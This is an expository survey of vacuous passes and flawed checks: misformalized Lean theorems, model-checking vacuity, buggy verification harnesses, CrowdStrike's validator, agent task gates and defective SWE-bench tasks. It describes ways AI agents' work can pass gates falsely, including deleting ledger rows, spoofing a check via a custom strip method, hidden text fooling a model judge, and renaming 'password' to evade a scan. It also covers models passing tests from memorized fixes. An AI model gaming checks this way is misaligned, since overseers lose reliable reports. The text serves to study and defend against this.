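Since $b^2-4b+5=(b-2)^2+1$, the set $N$ is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and $M$ is {2, 5, 10, …}. The right answer is that $M$ is a proper subset of $N$. The Lean version uses natural numbers. When $b$ is 1, 2 or 3, $b^2-4b$ should be negative, but Lean evaluates it as 0 and the formula gives 5. The set $N$ becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which does not contain 2, an element of $M$. The formal statement is therefore false, and $N$ is instead a proper subset of $M$.

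Contradictory hypotheses have the reverse effect and make a theorem trivially true. An earlier version of CombiBench included a hard problem from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word in the letters a and b, with shortest period $N$. A number is a period if shifting the word by that many places leaves it unchanged. The translator expressed "shortest" as "no number smaller than $N$ is a period".

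Shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so zero is always a period smaller than $N$, and no word can satisfy the hypothesis. A solver can derive a contradiction in a few lines and conclude anything, including the desired result. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the pass is vacuous, like that of the empty list in the sorting test. The hypothesis should require only that no number strictly between 0 and $N$ be a period.

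A FormalMath problem has a similar flaw that is harder to spot. The problem assumes that for every positive $n$, the terms $a_d$ of a sequence, taken over all divisors $d$ of $n$, add up to $2^n$. The Lean version omits "positive". Lean's mathematical library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for $n=0$ the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1.

### What the checkers can decide

Some of the audit's checkers find risky arithmetic expressions and try to prove them safe. For a subtraction $a-b$ of natural numbers, a checker tries to derive $b\le a$ from the theorem's hypotheses and reports the expression if it can't. Another checker searches for counterexamples among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Another tries to prove that the hypotheses contradict each other, as $x<0$ and $x>0$ do.

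Finding a counterexample or a proof of contradiction is conclusive, but a search can fail even when one exists. The smallest counterexample may be larger than 10, or the contradiction may need a longer argument than the automated methods can find. More computing power would help, but no algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic.

A true theorem with satisfiable hypotheses can also be the wrong theorem. A problem from the 1983 Olympiad asks solvers to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and to determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. Another problem defines an operation $a*b=a^b+b^a$ and asks for a proof that $2*6=100$. One version omits the definition and asks only for a proof that $2^6+6^2=100$. Searching for counterexamples and contradictions can't reveal either omission, because these statements are true.

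Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare the Lean statements with the original problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate model they tested, found 87% of the labelled errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. It did worst on wrong translations, where nothing was obviously missing. Newer models may do better, but with results like these a person still has to check every reported error.

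### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware engineers have been dealing with vacuous passes since the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that explore every reachable state of a model of a system to decide whether a property holds. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, use the property "every request is eventually acknowledged" as their main example:

$$AG(\text{req} \Rightarrow AF\,\text{ack}).$$

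Here $AG$ means "in every reachable state" and $AF$ means "eventually, whatever happens". If a system never receives a request, the property holds, even if the part that sends acknowledgments is broken.

The standard definition comes from Beer and colleagues at IBM. Write $\varphi[\psi\leftarrow x]$ for the formula $\varphi$ with its part $\psi$ replaced by $x$. A property $\varphi$ that holds in a model $K$ is vacuous in $\psi$ if

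$$K \models \varphi[\psi\leftarrow x]\quad\text{for every formula } x.$$

In other words, that part of the property could be anything and the system would still pass.

Nobody can try every formula $x$, but if $\psi$ occurs only once, a single replacement is enough. In the example, $\psi$ is "an acknowledgment eventually follows". Making $\psi$ harder to satisfy can only make the whole property harder to satisfy, so the hardest replacement is "false". If the system passes with "false", it will pass with anything. (For a part under a negation, the hardest replacement is "true".) The property becomes

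$$AG(\text{req} \Rightarrow \text{false}),$$

which means that no request ever occurs. If the model checker finds that this holds, the original pass was vacuous.

If it doesn't hold, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run of the system containing a request. The original property holds in every run, so the system acknowledges this request. The run is therefore a witness that the property didn't pass merely because requests never occur, and an engineer can inspect it to see whether it shows the behaviour the property was meant to cover.

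In a 1997 paper quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik, IBM researchers reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They found that every one of these passes pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. This is much stronger evidence than a count of warnings, but it comes from one company's hardware projects.

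Some specifications are empty whatever the system does. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize requirements written in English. One requirement was that a vehicle should exceed a speed of 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote

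$$\Diamond_{[0,30]}\big((v>100)\Rightarrow \Box_{[0,20]}(v>100)\big).$$

This requires that at some moment in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is above 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every car passes. A car that is at or below 100 at some moment, such as a parked car, passes because the "if" part is false at that moment. A car that stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds also passes. The participant needed "and" instead of "if". Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that finds such mistakes from the formula alone, before anyone tests a system.

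Vacuity detection doesn't catch the flaw in SECTOR's holding-pattern test, because it changes the formula and leaves the system as it is. If someone replaces the test's comparison of measured and expected widths with "false", the test fails as soon as an aircraft flies a holding pattern, so the original pass is not vacuous under the definition. The witness is a flight in which the test compared the two widths, but the formula doesn't show that one faulty speed changed both.

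The method could detect the flaw if the test literally compared $x$ with $x$, because replacing both occurrences together would leave the comparison true. But in SECTOR, the two sides were different expressions, and only the simulator's code connected them. To find the flaw, Canedo had to change the code and see whether the verdict changed.

### Specification errors in bounded model checking

Similar self-comparisons occur in formally verified software. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied bounded model checking, which works directly on a program's code and examines every execution up to a limit, such as a maximum number of loop repetitions. For each function, a developer writes a harness, a short program that allows arbitrary inputs, restricts them with assumptions, calls the function and asserts what should be true afterwards.

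Kolyakov and colleagues studied 2,005 of these verification tasks from 24 open-source projects in C and Rust. They found specification errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of the 35 still passed verification.

In eight of the errors, the check compared a piece of data with itself. One was in mlkem-native, a library for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. One of the library's functions should either copy new data into a buffer or leave the buffer unchanged, depending on a flag. To check the second case, the developers saved the buffer's memory address before the call instead of its contents. After the call, that address still pointed to the same buffer, so the check compared the buffer with itself and would pass whatever the function had done to it.

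Five errors came from the order in which C evaluates operators. The developers of s2n-tls, an encryption library, wanted to check that a high byte and a low byte combine to give a stored number:

`assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);`

C evaluates `==` before `|`, so this first compares the low byte with the stored number and then ORs the result with the high byte. If the high byte is nonzero, the whole expression is nonzero, which C treats as true, so the assertion passes.

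Another eight errors were in the conditions that select inputs. The developers of a harness in the Rust project x86_64 needed to separate ordinary addresses from two special ones, A and B. They wrote "the address is not A *or* it is not B", which is true of every address. The harness for ordinary addresses kept only inputs that made this condition false, so it had no inputs to check and passed.

The 35 harnesses are less than 2% of the tasks, but the true number of errors could be higher. A language model flagged suspicious specifications and one of the researchers reviewed them, so the study leaves out any errors the model didn't flag. The typical task covered 98% of the lines it could reach, but high coverage doesn't rule out such errors.

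### Proofs that a specification is impossible

Some specifications are too strict, and a proof checker can verify this. *Vero*, a benchmark by Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), contains 43 software projects in which AI agents must prove that programs meet formal specifications and, in one mode, also write the programs. An agent may fail because a specification is wrong, so the benchmark also accepts proofs that the task is defective.

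This is possible because each specification in Vero applies to any program, and not just to the reference solution. Let $S(p)$ mean that program $p$ meets specification $S$. An agent can prove that the reference solution $r$ breaks at least one specification. It can also prove that no program meets a particular specification:

$$\neg\exists p\; S(p).$$

Finally, it can prove that several specifications conflict, meaning that a program can meet each one separately but no program can meet them all:

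$$\neg\exists p\;\big(S_1(p)\wedge\dots\wedge S_k(p)\big).$$

One conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text that uses the equals sign as padding. One specification required the program to recognize the equals sign as padding. Another required the program to reject every character whose code lies between those of "9" and "A", which includes the equals sign. Both specifications had passed human review, and each looks reasonable alone. The conflict was fixed by exempting the equals sign from the second specification.

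Before release, Ye and colleagues used this method to find 38 defective specifications in nine of the 43 projects. Sixteen of these came from mistranslations in a single project, so the 38 were not all separate mistakes. The researchers also judged every case by hand, which was warranted because their first repair of four specifications about counting bits was wrong. A second AI agent rejected that repair. After fixing all seven defective specifications in the project that contained those four, the researchers proved that the reference solution met each of them.

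A proof of impossibility can only expose a specification that is too strict. The sorting specification that requires only ordered output is easy to satisfy, so such an audit would not flag it. Ye and colleagues acknowledged this limit and reviewed all the specifications by hand.

### Why people still have to read the statement

Finding a wrong statement can take many kinds of knowledge, as a catalogue of corrected errors shows. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a Google DeepMind-run collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. The collection's contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts into three levels and six types.

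| Level | Type | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntax | 9 | Misplaced brackets |
| Translation | Semantics of Lean | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" includes the zeros above a polynomial's degree, so no polynomial qualifies |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | A missing hypothesis or a wrong quantifier |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | "Subgraph" where the problem needs "induced subgraph" |
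| Source | Reporting | 15 | A later paper leaves out "at most" |
| Source | Mathematics | 1 | The published problem lacks an upper bound and is trivial |

Of the 291 errors, 252 arose in translation. A careful reader who knows Lean can find these by comparing the formal statement with the original text. For the other 39, that comparison isn't enough, because the text itself was incomplete or wrong. To find these, a reader has to know what mathematicians in the field take for granted, or go back to an older paper. The catalogue includes only errors that people found, so the subtler types may be underrepresented.

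Automated provers can help find misstated problems by trying to prove them. If a supposedly hard open problem has a three-line proof, the statement is probably wrong. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a problem about infinite graphs, which helped reveal that "at most" was missing from the statement. But a proof of an open problem can also be a real discovery, and someone has to read the statement to tell which it is. The project's maintainers therefore inspect every claimed solution by hand.

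Human reviewers also miss errors. A later audit of 100 reviewed statements from the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the originals but were no easier to prove, four were unprovable and three were too weak. In this sample, then, few of the errors could have given an AI system undeserved credit.

It also helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, its Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes. Nobody could have shaped that statement to fit the proof. Canedo gained the same kind of independence by taking holding speeds from published rules.

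People may disagree about which problem a proof has solved. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version, written in Lean, of a problem by Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online catalogue. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis but that the proof didn't use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the system exploited a version weaker than Erdős had intended. Both can be right, because the first compares the proof with the Lean statement and the second compares that statement with what Erdős meant.

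People can at least skip the proofs. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that starts from a theorem and collects the definitions and other items that can affect its meaning. It leaves out anything used only in proofs, because Lean has already checked those. In a project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depended on 227 items, but a person needed to read only 14 of them. This count assumes that Lean's standard libraries are correct, and it doesn't measure hours of work. The reduction also varies by project, and in a cryptography project that consisted largely of definitions, the tool removed only 27% of the items on average.

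## Release gates that passed faulty or missing work

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The update had passed a release gate, a program CrowdStrike calls the Content Validator.

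### What CrowdStrike's validator compared

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors a computer for signs of attack. The company can send it new detection rules without changing the sensor's code. Each rule follows a template, which lists the fields the rule can match against activity on the computer. For each field, a rule gives either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a way for Windows programs to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for this template, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the validator compared new rules with the definitions file. It therefore did not test whether customers' sensors could process the rules, which was what the company needed to know.

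One of two new rules released on 19 July had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator passed it because the definitions file listed a 21st field. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list and crashed. This part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

SECTOR's holding-pattern test took its expected value from the code it was testing. The expectations in CrowdStrike's validator came from a separate file, but nothing checked that the file agreed with the code.

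All 12 automated test cases and the March stress test missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. Four rules released between 5 March and 24 April also worked without using that field. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the stress test, the earlier releases and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" as reasons for releasing the July rules, although none of these was evidence that the 21st field worked.

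CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added checks at several stages.

| Stage | What the new check requires | Date in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | A template's code supplies the right number of inputs | In use from 27 July |
| Testing a template | Every field works with a specific pattern as well as a wildcard | By 6 August |
| Validating a rule | The 21st field of this template contains only a wildcard | By 6 August |
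| Validating a rule | The rule uses no more fields than the sensor supplies | Planned for 19 August |
| Testing a rule | Every new rule goes through tests before release | By 6 August |
| Running the sensor | The requested input is within the list | Added 25 July |

A rule with a specific pattern in every field is a known-answer control for a template, because a working sensor must be able to process it. Running each new rule on a real sensor comes closest to testing the intended property, because the result doesn't depend on the definitions file. CrowdStrike also began releasing rules in stages, which limits the damage from any fault the tests miss. In July, the company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes.

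Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 7,000 flights, argues in a lawsuit against CrowdStrike that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. A Georgia judge allowed much of the suit to proceed, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta's claim is an allegation, not a court finding, but it is supported by CrowdStrike's account that a sensor with the faulty rule crashed the next time Windows notified it of relevant activity.

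### Gates that accept missing work

Systems that run AI agents, which take actions such as editing files, also need gates to determine when a task is finished. In many systems, a task counts as finished when the agent reports that it is. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that ignores this report and runs a gate that reads the agent's files after each attempt. If the gate rejects them, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The paper's catalogue has 69 tasks, including contracts, clinical notes and bug fixes, and every gate is an ordinary deterministic program.

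In one task, the agent has to repair a ledger whose debits and credits don't match. The gate required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because both totals would then be zero and no uncategorized transactions would remain. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

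Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a gate vacuous, borrowing the term from model checking. The repaired gate has a list of the original transactions and requires all of them to be present. This is better than just requiring a non-empty ledger, because it also catches an agent that deletes only the awkward entries.

A gate can also be vacuous when no work is missing. One gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. A US case citation names a reporter, the series of volumes that published the decision. The gate searched the document for citations that used the reporter abbreviations in a reference file, then checked each citation it found against the same file, so none could fail. It passed a document citing the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100".

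The gate never examined this citation because the abbreviation "F.3d" wasn't in the reference file. The search found no citations, so the gate found no invalid ones and passed the document. F.3d is a very common reporter of federal appeals decisions, so an invented case could pass without citing an obscure source.

To fix this, the gate has to find citations without relying on the reference file. It also needs a rule for reporters that the file doesn't list, since rejecting all of them would cause false rejections. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat their reference files as incomplete, so they don't count a missing entry as proof that a case is invented.

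### Gates that accept the subject's own answer

A gate can also apply an exact criterion to a value that the party being judged supplies. The check has the form $Q(f(s))$, where $s$ is the thing being judged, $f$ reads some property of it and $Q$ is the criterion. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the check self-attested if $s$ can set $f(s)$ whether or not $s$ has the property.

Their own system contained an example. It required every passing verdict to include a reason, and it rejected any reason that was empty once spaces were removed. It removed them by calling the `strip` method of the text object that held the reason. A gate could therefore return an empty text object with a custom `strip` that returned "looks-fine". The system would check "looks-fine" instead of the empty text and accept the verdict.

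Requiring something to be present wouldn't have helped here, because the text object was present. The fix was to call Python's built-in `strip`, which the object can't replace.

Test stand-ins can cause the same problem. The system's installer had a passing test, but the test used a fake copy of Python that accepted every installation, including a kind that many real systems refuse. When the developers rewrote the test to check where the installer put its files, five of the seven cases failed on the old version of the installer.

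Two commercial AI agents found these defects and a similar one while auditing code they hadn't written. The researchers reproduced each finding by hand. They give no rate for self-attested checks because nobody knows how many the agents missed.

### Mutants made without consulting the gate

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often their gates were wrong by using mutation testing on the agents' finished work. Most of that work isn't program code, so they changed data files and documents as well as Python. They started from versions that the gates had accepted, then emptied each file, filled it with blank space or replaced its contents with filler text. Applying these three changes to 57 tasks gave 171 defective mutants. They also made 62 mutants with harmless changes to measure false rejections.

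The type of change determined each mutant's label before any gate ran. If the researchers had instead discarded mutants as "equivalent" whenever a gate missed the change, they would have removed every false acceptance, so even a gate that passed everything would have had none.

An automated test also keeps the program that makes the mutants from using the gates. It scans that program's source code and fails if the program imports a gate, opens a gate's source file, treats a named task specially or starts another program. This blocks the ordinary ways of using the gates, but the same people still wrote the gates and chose the changes. Canedo's hand-picked faults had the same weakness.

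Mechanical changes can't easily produce work that meets a stated requirement but defeats its intent, so the researchers used five AI agents to write such changes. Each agent saw a task's instructions, its description and the finished work, but not the gate. They produced 38 mutants for ten tasks. Some kept the heading of a contract clause but negated the obligation beneath it. Another renamed `password` to `passwd` to get past a scan for exposed credentials.

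### Error rates before and after repair

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. They counted the test cases kept to prevent each defect from returning, so one gate can account for several. In 20 cases the gate accepted a defective mutant, and in 14 more it still did so after a partial repair. In two it rejected good work, and in 11 it reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work. They describe all 47 as vacuous, but by their breakdown only 34 were false acceptances.

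After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 defective mutants, 171 mechanical and 38 written by AI agents. Zero failures in a finite sample doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ that is close enough to the observed rate $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p=0$, squaring both sides and dividing by $p$ gives $p\le z^2(1-p)/n$. Solving for $p$,

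$$p\le\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{209+3.84}\approx1.8\%.$$

The harmless mutants don't belong in $n$, because a gate can't falsely accept good work. An earlier version of the paper included them and got 1.4%.

The 1.8% bound is still optimistic, because it is calculated as if the 209 mutants were separate trials of the same kind. For the 38 mutants written by AI agents, the bound is 9.2%. The three mechanical changes all destroy the whole file, so they are nearly the same test repeated three times. Counting each of the 57 tasks once would give a bound of about 6.3% for these changes.

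A more serious problem is that the researchers had used these mutants to find and repair the defects. They kept making repairs until the mutants revealed no more defects, so the final score had to be zero, regardless of how the gates handled other faulty work. A gate that stored copies of the 209 defective files and rejected only those would get the same score. The Wilson formula assumes that nobody adjusted the gates to fit the sample, but the researchers had done so. The mutation scores from the OASIs trial had the same weakness.

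Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore left the repaired gates unchanged and made new edits that removed the work's content but kept its structure. They emptied the fields of data files, deleted the text under headings and replaced the body of each Python function with a statement that does nothing.

| | Mechanical mutants used for repairs | Fresh mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 57 | 54 |
| Defective mutants | 171 | 60 |
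| False acceptances | 0 | 14 (23.3%) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0% to 2.2% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Harmless mutants | 62 | 35 |
| False rejections | 0 | 0 |

The gates accepted 21 of the 67 fresh mutants originally labelled defective. The researchers reviewed those 21 by hand and removed seven whose labels were wrong, leaving 14 accepted out of 60 (23.3%). For example, one task forbids fixed delays in tests. Removing the body of every test also removes the delays, so the gate was right to pass the result. The paper doesn't mention a similar review of the mutants that the gates rejected. If any of those were also mislabelled, removing them would raise the rate slightly.

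Ten of the 14 false acceptances came from rules such as "every dataset's license is in the allowlist", which an empty list of datasets satisfies. The researchers had not generalized their earlier repairs, as three other false acceptances show especially clearly. They had repaired a gate that accepted an operations manual with all its headings and no text beneath them, but the gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing terms still had the same flaw. The original mutants couldn't reveal it because emptying a file also removes its headings.

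The 23.3% applies to this kind of change and doesn't predict how often the gates would accept an agent's real mistakes. Once the researchers repair the 14 failures, these mutants will no longer measure quality, so a new estimate will need new changes.

### Checks that never ran

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the tasks, the gates and the mechanical changes themselves, so their rates describe one project's gates. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied 13 checks in a different system, an AI agent that builds interactive browser content. Xu counted a build as broken if a model judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work, and as acceptable if it passed the judge, went live and drew no complaints.

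After a correction for testing 13 checks at once, only two clearly flagged broken builds more often than acceptable ones. The better of the two flagged 27% of broken builds and 5% of acceptable ones. Xu detected no difference for nine checks. One of these nine flagged 174 of 175 broken builds and all 175 acceptable ones, and three others never flagged anything.

A check with no detectable difference may still do its own narrow job, if that job has little to do with whether a build works. But a blank-screen detector failed at its job, flagging none of 90 builds that people had labelled blank. It looks for nearly identical colours at a few sample points. Measuring average brightness wouldn't have been much better, because the best cutoff caught 84% of blank builds but also flagged 66% of acceptable ones.

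The system also skipped some checks when it classified a build as unsafe to test, and recorded each skipped check as a pass. In four runs, this happened for 144 of 895 broken builds and only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. If a system skips a fraction $s$ of broken builds, its checks can catch at most $1-s$ of them. Here that limit is about 84%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had a similar problem in their own measurements. At one stage, 84 of their 233 mechanical mutants received the verdict "could not run" and dropped out of the calculation, which made the false acceptance rate look perfect. Another error had left out 24 tasks. Xu recommends recording whether each check flagged a problem, ran without flagging one, or didn't run.

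### Requiring a judge's approval as well

Some requirements are hard to express as a program, so developers may want a language model to judge them. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring a judge's approval in addition to a gate's can't raise the false acceptance rate. Let $D$ be a fixed set of defective work, $A_G$ the work that the gate accepts and $A_J$ the work that the judge accepts. The combined check accepts only what both accept, so

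$$\frac{|D\cap A_G\cap A_J|}{|D|}\le\frac{|D\cap A_G|}{|D|}.$$

Combining the checks can raise the rate of false rejections but never lower it, because the combined check rejects any good work that either the gate or the judge rejects.

The proof makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy. Even if text hidden in the work tricks the judge into approving it, the gate can still reject it. If approval from either the judge or the gate were enough, both inequalities would reverse, and work that tricked the judge could pass without the gate's approval. The researchers' software therefore allows only the version that requires both approvals.

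The proof compares verdicts on fixed work, but an agent gets another attempt after a rejection. If a gate accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of defective attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of $m$ defective attempts is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. When $\alpha$ is 23.3%, the chance over four defective attempts is about 65%. A judge that wrongly rejects good work can therefore cause harm the proof doesn't cover, because the agent's next attempt may be defective and pass both checks.

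Adding a model judge to a release gate helps only if the judge rejects defective work that the gate accepts. In *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI agents, model verifiers accepted 49.4% of incomplete work and rejected 6.6% of valid work. Suppose work had to pass both a judge with those rates and a gate that accepts 23.3% of defective work and rejects no good work. If their errors were independent, together they would accept about 11.5% of defective work. If the judge approved everything the gate wrongly accepts, the rate would stay at 23.3%. In both cases, they would reject 6.6% of good work.

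*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes a system that accepts a change to a computer network only if both deterministic checks and a model verifier approve the evidence. The researchers made 24 altered sets of evidence, each with one of four kinds of visible defect that the deterministic checks didn't cover, such as an observation contradicted by a later one. Two models, acting as the verifier, assessed every set three times, and both accepted all 24. A simple program that the researchers wrote to detect those four kinds of defect rejected all 24 and accepted the six unaltered sets, but it can't recognize any other kind.

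## SWE-bench tests that misjudged code changes

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote each gate for the task it checked. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, instead reuses tests that programmers had written only to confirm that one particular fix worked.

### How a past fix becomes a task

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users of a project open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. A programmer who wants to resolve it submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran each one's tests with and without the fix, and kept it only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. This left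 2,294 tasks.

For each SWE-bench task, an agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix. The agent writes a patch (a set of edits) without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with older tests that should still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

Each task's tests fail on the unfixed code and pass on the reference solution, which gives the task two known-answer controls. But an agent's patch usually differs from both, and Jimenez and colleagues wanted agents to be free to find their own solutions. The construction process did not check whether the tests would accept a different correct patch or reject a plausible wrong one.

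OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent might reasonably make the setting work. But the maintainers had decided to phase it out, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they settled on in a pull request discussion that the agent never sees.

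### The 2024 screening

To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the issue was too vague and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if either rating from any developer was 2 or 3.

The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Altogether, the screening removed 68.3% of tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from dropping hard tasks.

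The rating form had a scale only for tests that reject correct patches. A developer who noticed that the tests would accept a wrong patch could only mention it in a free-text box. Using the most severe of three ratings also can't help when all three developers miss a defect. To see that a test is too strict, a developer has to think of a correct fix that differs from the reference solution and work out that it would fail.

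### The failures that remained

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The company ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

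The reviewers found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One task with overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. A user wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the new tests import that function by name. If an agent reads type hints correctly but gives its helper another name, or writes no helper, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run, even if the diagrams are correct. Testing the generated diagram would avoid this, as would giving the name in the task description.

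In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover more than the description does. The function `nthroot_mod` finds values of $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

which means that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $p$ divides $a$, then $x=0$ is a solution, but the function left it out. The example in the issue has $a=17^2$, $n=5$ and $p=17$.

The original pull request fixed the missing zero and two other issues, and it also made the function work when $p$ is not prime. Its tests cover all three issues, but the task description mentions only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

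The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 defective tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is defective. If no agent could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 percentage points above the 80.9% that the best system had already reached.

### Success on nearly impossible tasks

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning described such a parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", two versions of Django. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes during training.

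A task with a hidden requirement can therefore serve as a control. An agent that knows only the issue and the code should nearly always fail it, so a pass is a reason to ask where the agent got the missing detail. The patch may work, but the pass is no longer evidence that the agent can solve a problem it hasn't seen before.

An agent that passes might have memorized the detail, but it might also have guessed it or inferred it from the surrounding code, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. OpenAI therefore looked for direct evidence of memorization. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, varying the prompts to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced details of the fix or the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one task, produced the corrected code and its line numbers.

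GPT-5 had seen the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a separate model checked the strongest examples for leaks and people reviewed the ones OpenAI published. These examples are good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised any model's score. Having seen a task helps more when the tests are strict, because a model that remembers the original fix can match details that other models have to guess. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

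### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from the history of real projects, but the tasks are longer and cover several programming languages. People added written requirements to each issue to make the tests fairer. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of these tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Each flagged task then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests and read the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined the task.

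| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 tasks with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in one broken task, from the OpenLibrary project, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. An agent that followed the instructions would fail the test.

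The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The agent-assisted review flagged about 30 tasks for this problem and the engineers flagged about 69, possibly because the engineers had to form an opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw any automated analysis, while the agents also investigated why models had failed. The engineers also gave tasks several labels more often, and OpenAI concluded that the agent-assisted review had undercounted overlapping problems.

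Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any defects the filter missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

### Why audits of failures miss wrong passes

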